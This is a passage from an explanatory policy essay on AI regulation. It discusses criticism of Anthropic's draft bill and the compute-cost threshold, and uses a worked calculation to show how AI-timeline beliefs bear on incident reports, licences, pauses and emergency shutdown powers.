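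The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made a version of this case against Anthropic's draft bill. Because it treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

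time = 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or 6.9 million hours

cost = 6.9 million × $2 = about $14 million

Many startups can raise $14 million. The state laws largely address this objection by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. But this can also exempt a well-funded lab that has not started selling anything.

Sacks thinks the draft is too broad and Hashim thinks it is too weak, but both see it as a danger to people other than Anthropic. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive. At the end of November, Amodei again asked Congress for regulation, but people outside Anthropic received his proposals coldly, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

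A lab's claims about the danger of AI can be true even if it profits from them, but its motives are a good reason not to rely on it for the evidence. Outside evaluators with real access would help whether the labs exaggerate the danger or hide it. Legislators can similarly judge a proposal by how it would affect the company proposing it. Outside audits with published results cost large labs money and could embarrass them, while a licence that takes two years to get would mostly keep out their future competitors.

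### How much does the urgency depend on pace?

A simple calculation can separate the measures that need short timelines from the ones that don't. Suppose a government can act now or wait two years for better evidence, and an AI disaster would cost $500 billion. If m is the number of years within which there is an even chance of the disaster, and the risk is the same every year, then:

chance of disaster during the wait = 1 − 2^(−2/m)

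Acting now is worthwhile if this chance, multiplied by the damage the measure would prevent, exceeds its cost. The costs and benefits below are invented, but their order is realistic:

| Measure | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Chance needed to justify it | Longest m that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $0.1 billion | 1% | 2% | 69 years |
| Licences | $10 billion | 20% | 10% | 13 years |
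| Enforced pause | $100 billion | 50% | 40% | 2.7 years |

Incident reports are worth having even for someone who expects no disaster for decades, while a pause makes sense only for someone who thinks disaster is very close. Opinions about the pace of progress matter most for measures in between, such as licences. Someone who revised m from 20 years to ten would raise their estimate of the chance of disaster during the wait from 7% to 13%, and would change their mind about licences but not about incident reports or a pause.

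The case for licences also depends on how well they work and how much damage a disaster would do. If licences prevented 5% of the damage instead of 20%, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were at least 40%, the same threshold as for the pause. Someone who thinks regulators are incompetent can therefore accept every forecast of the AI Futures Project and still oppose licences. People who fear human extinction would put the damage far above $500 billion, and might support licences even if they thought AGI was a long way off.

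The argument for urgency also holds if progress is steady, because 14 ECI points a year is fast enough to make a two-year delay harmful. Progress was faster than predicted, which shows that AI forecasts can be badly wrong and makes a distant median date less reassuring. Acceleration matters most for a cap on recursive self-improvement. Such a cap could be the most important rule if METR is right that AI is already doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, but it would have little to restrain for now if Anthropic was mostly catching up with OpenAI.

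A disaster could also happen before AGI. A model could be dangerously good at hacking while it is still bad at most office work. An economist who expects AGI in 2050 may therefore have good reason to want some rules in 2027.

The less burdensome measures are still incomplete. California's incident reports left out the Hugging Face attack. After late amendments, which critics describe in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the state's whistleblower law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. An engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify. Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies invited them. Legislators could close all of these gaps without settling any argument about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

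An emergency shutdown power is a less obvious case. It imposes little burden until someone uses it, so it can be worth having even if the danger is remote. But mistakenly shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could cause serious harm, so the law would need to require strong evidence and allow a quick appeal.

Licensing takes time to set up, because a government has to hire experts, write standards and hear objections before it can approve or refuse anything. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to start it sooner. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so if it is right, a licensing system begun now would probably arrive too late. Its forecasters have more reason to want emergency powers, or limits that labs adopt immediately, than licences. Licences make most sense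 if the danger is roughly three to ten years away, which is soon enough to justify the burden but leaves time to set them up.
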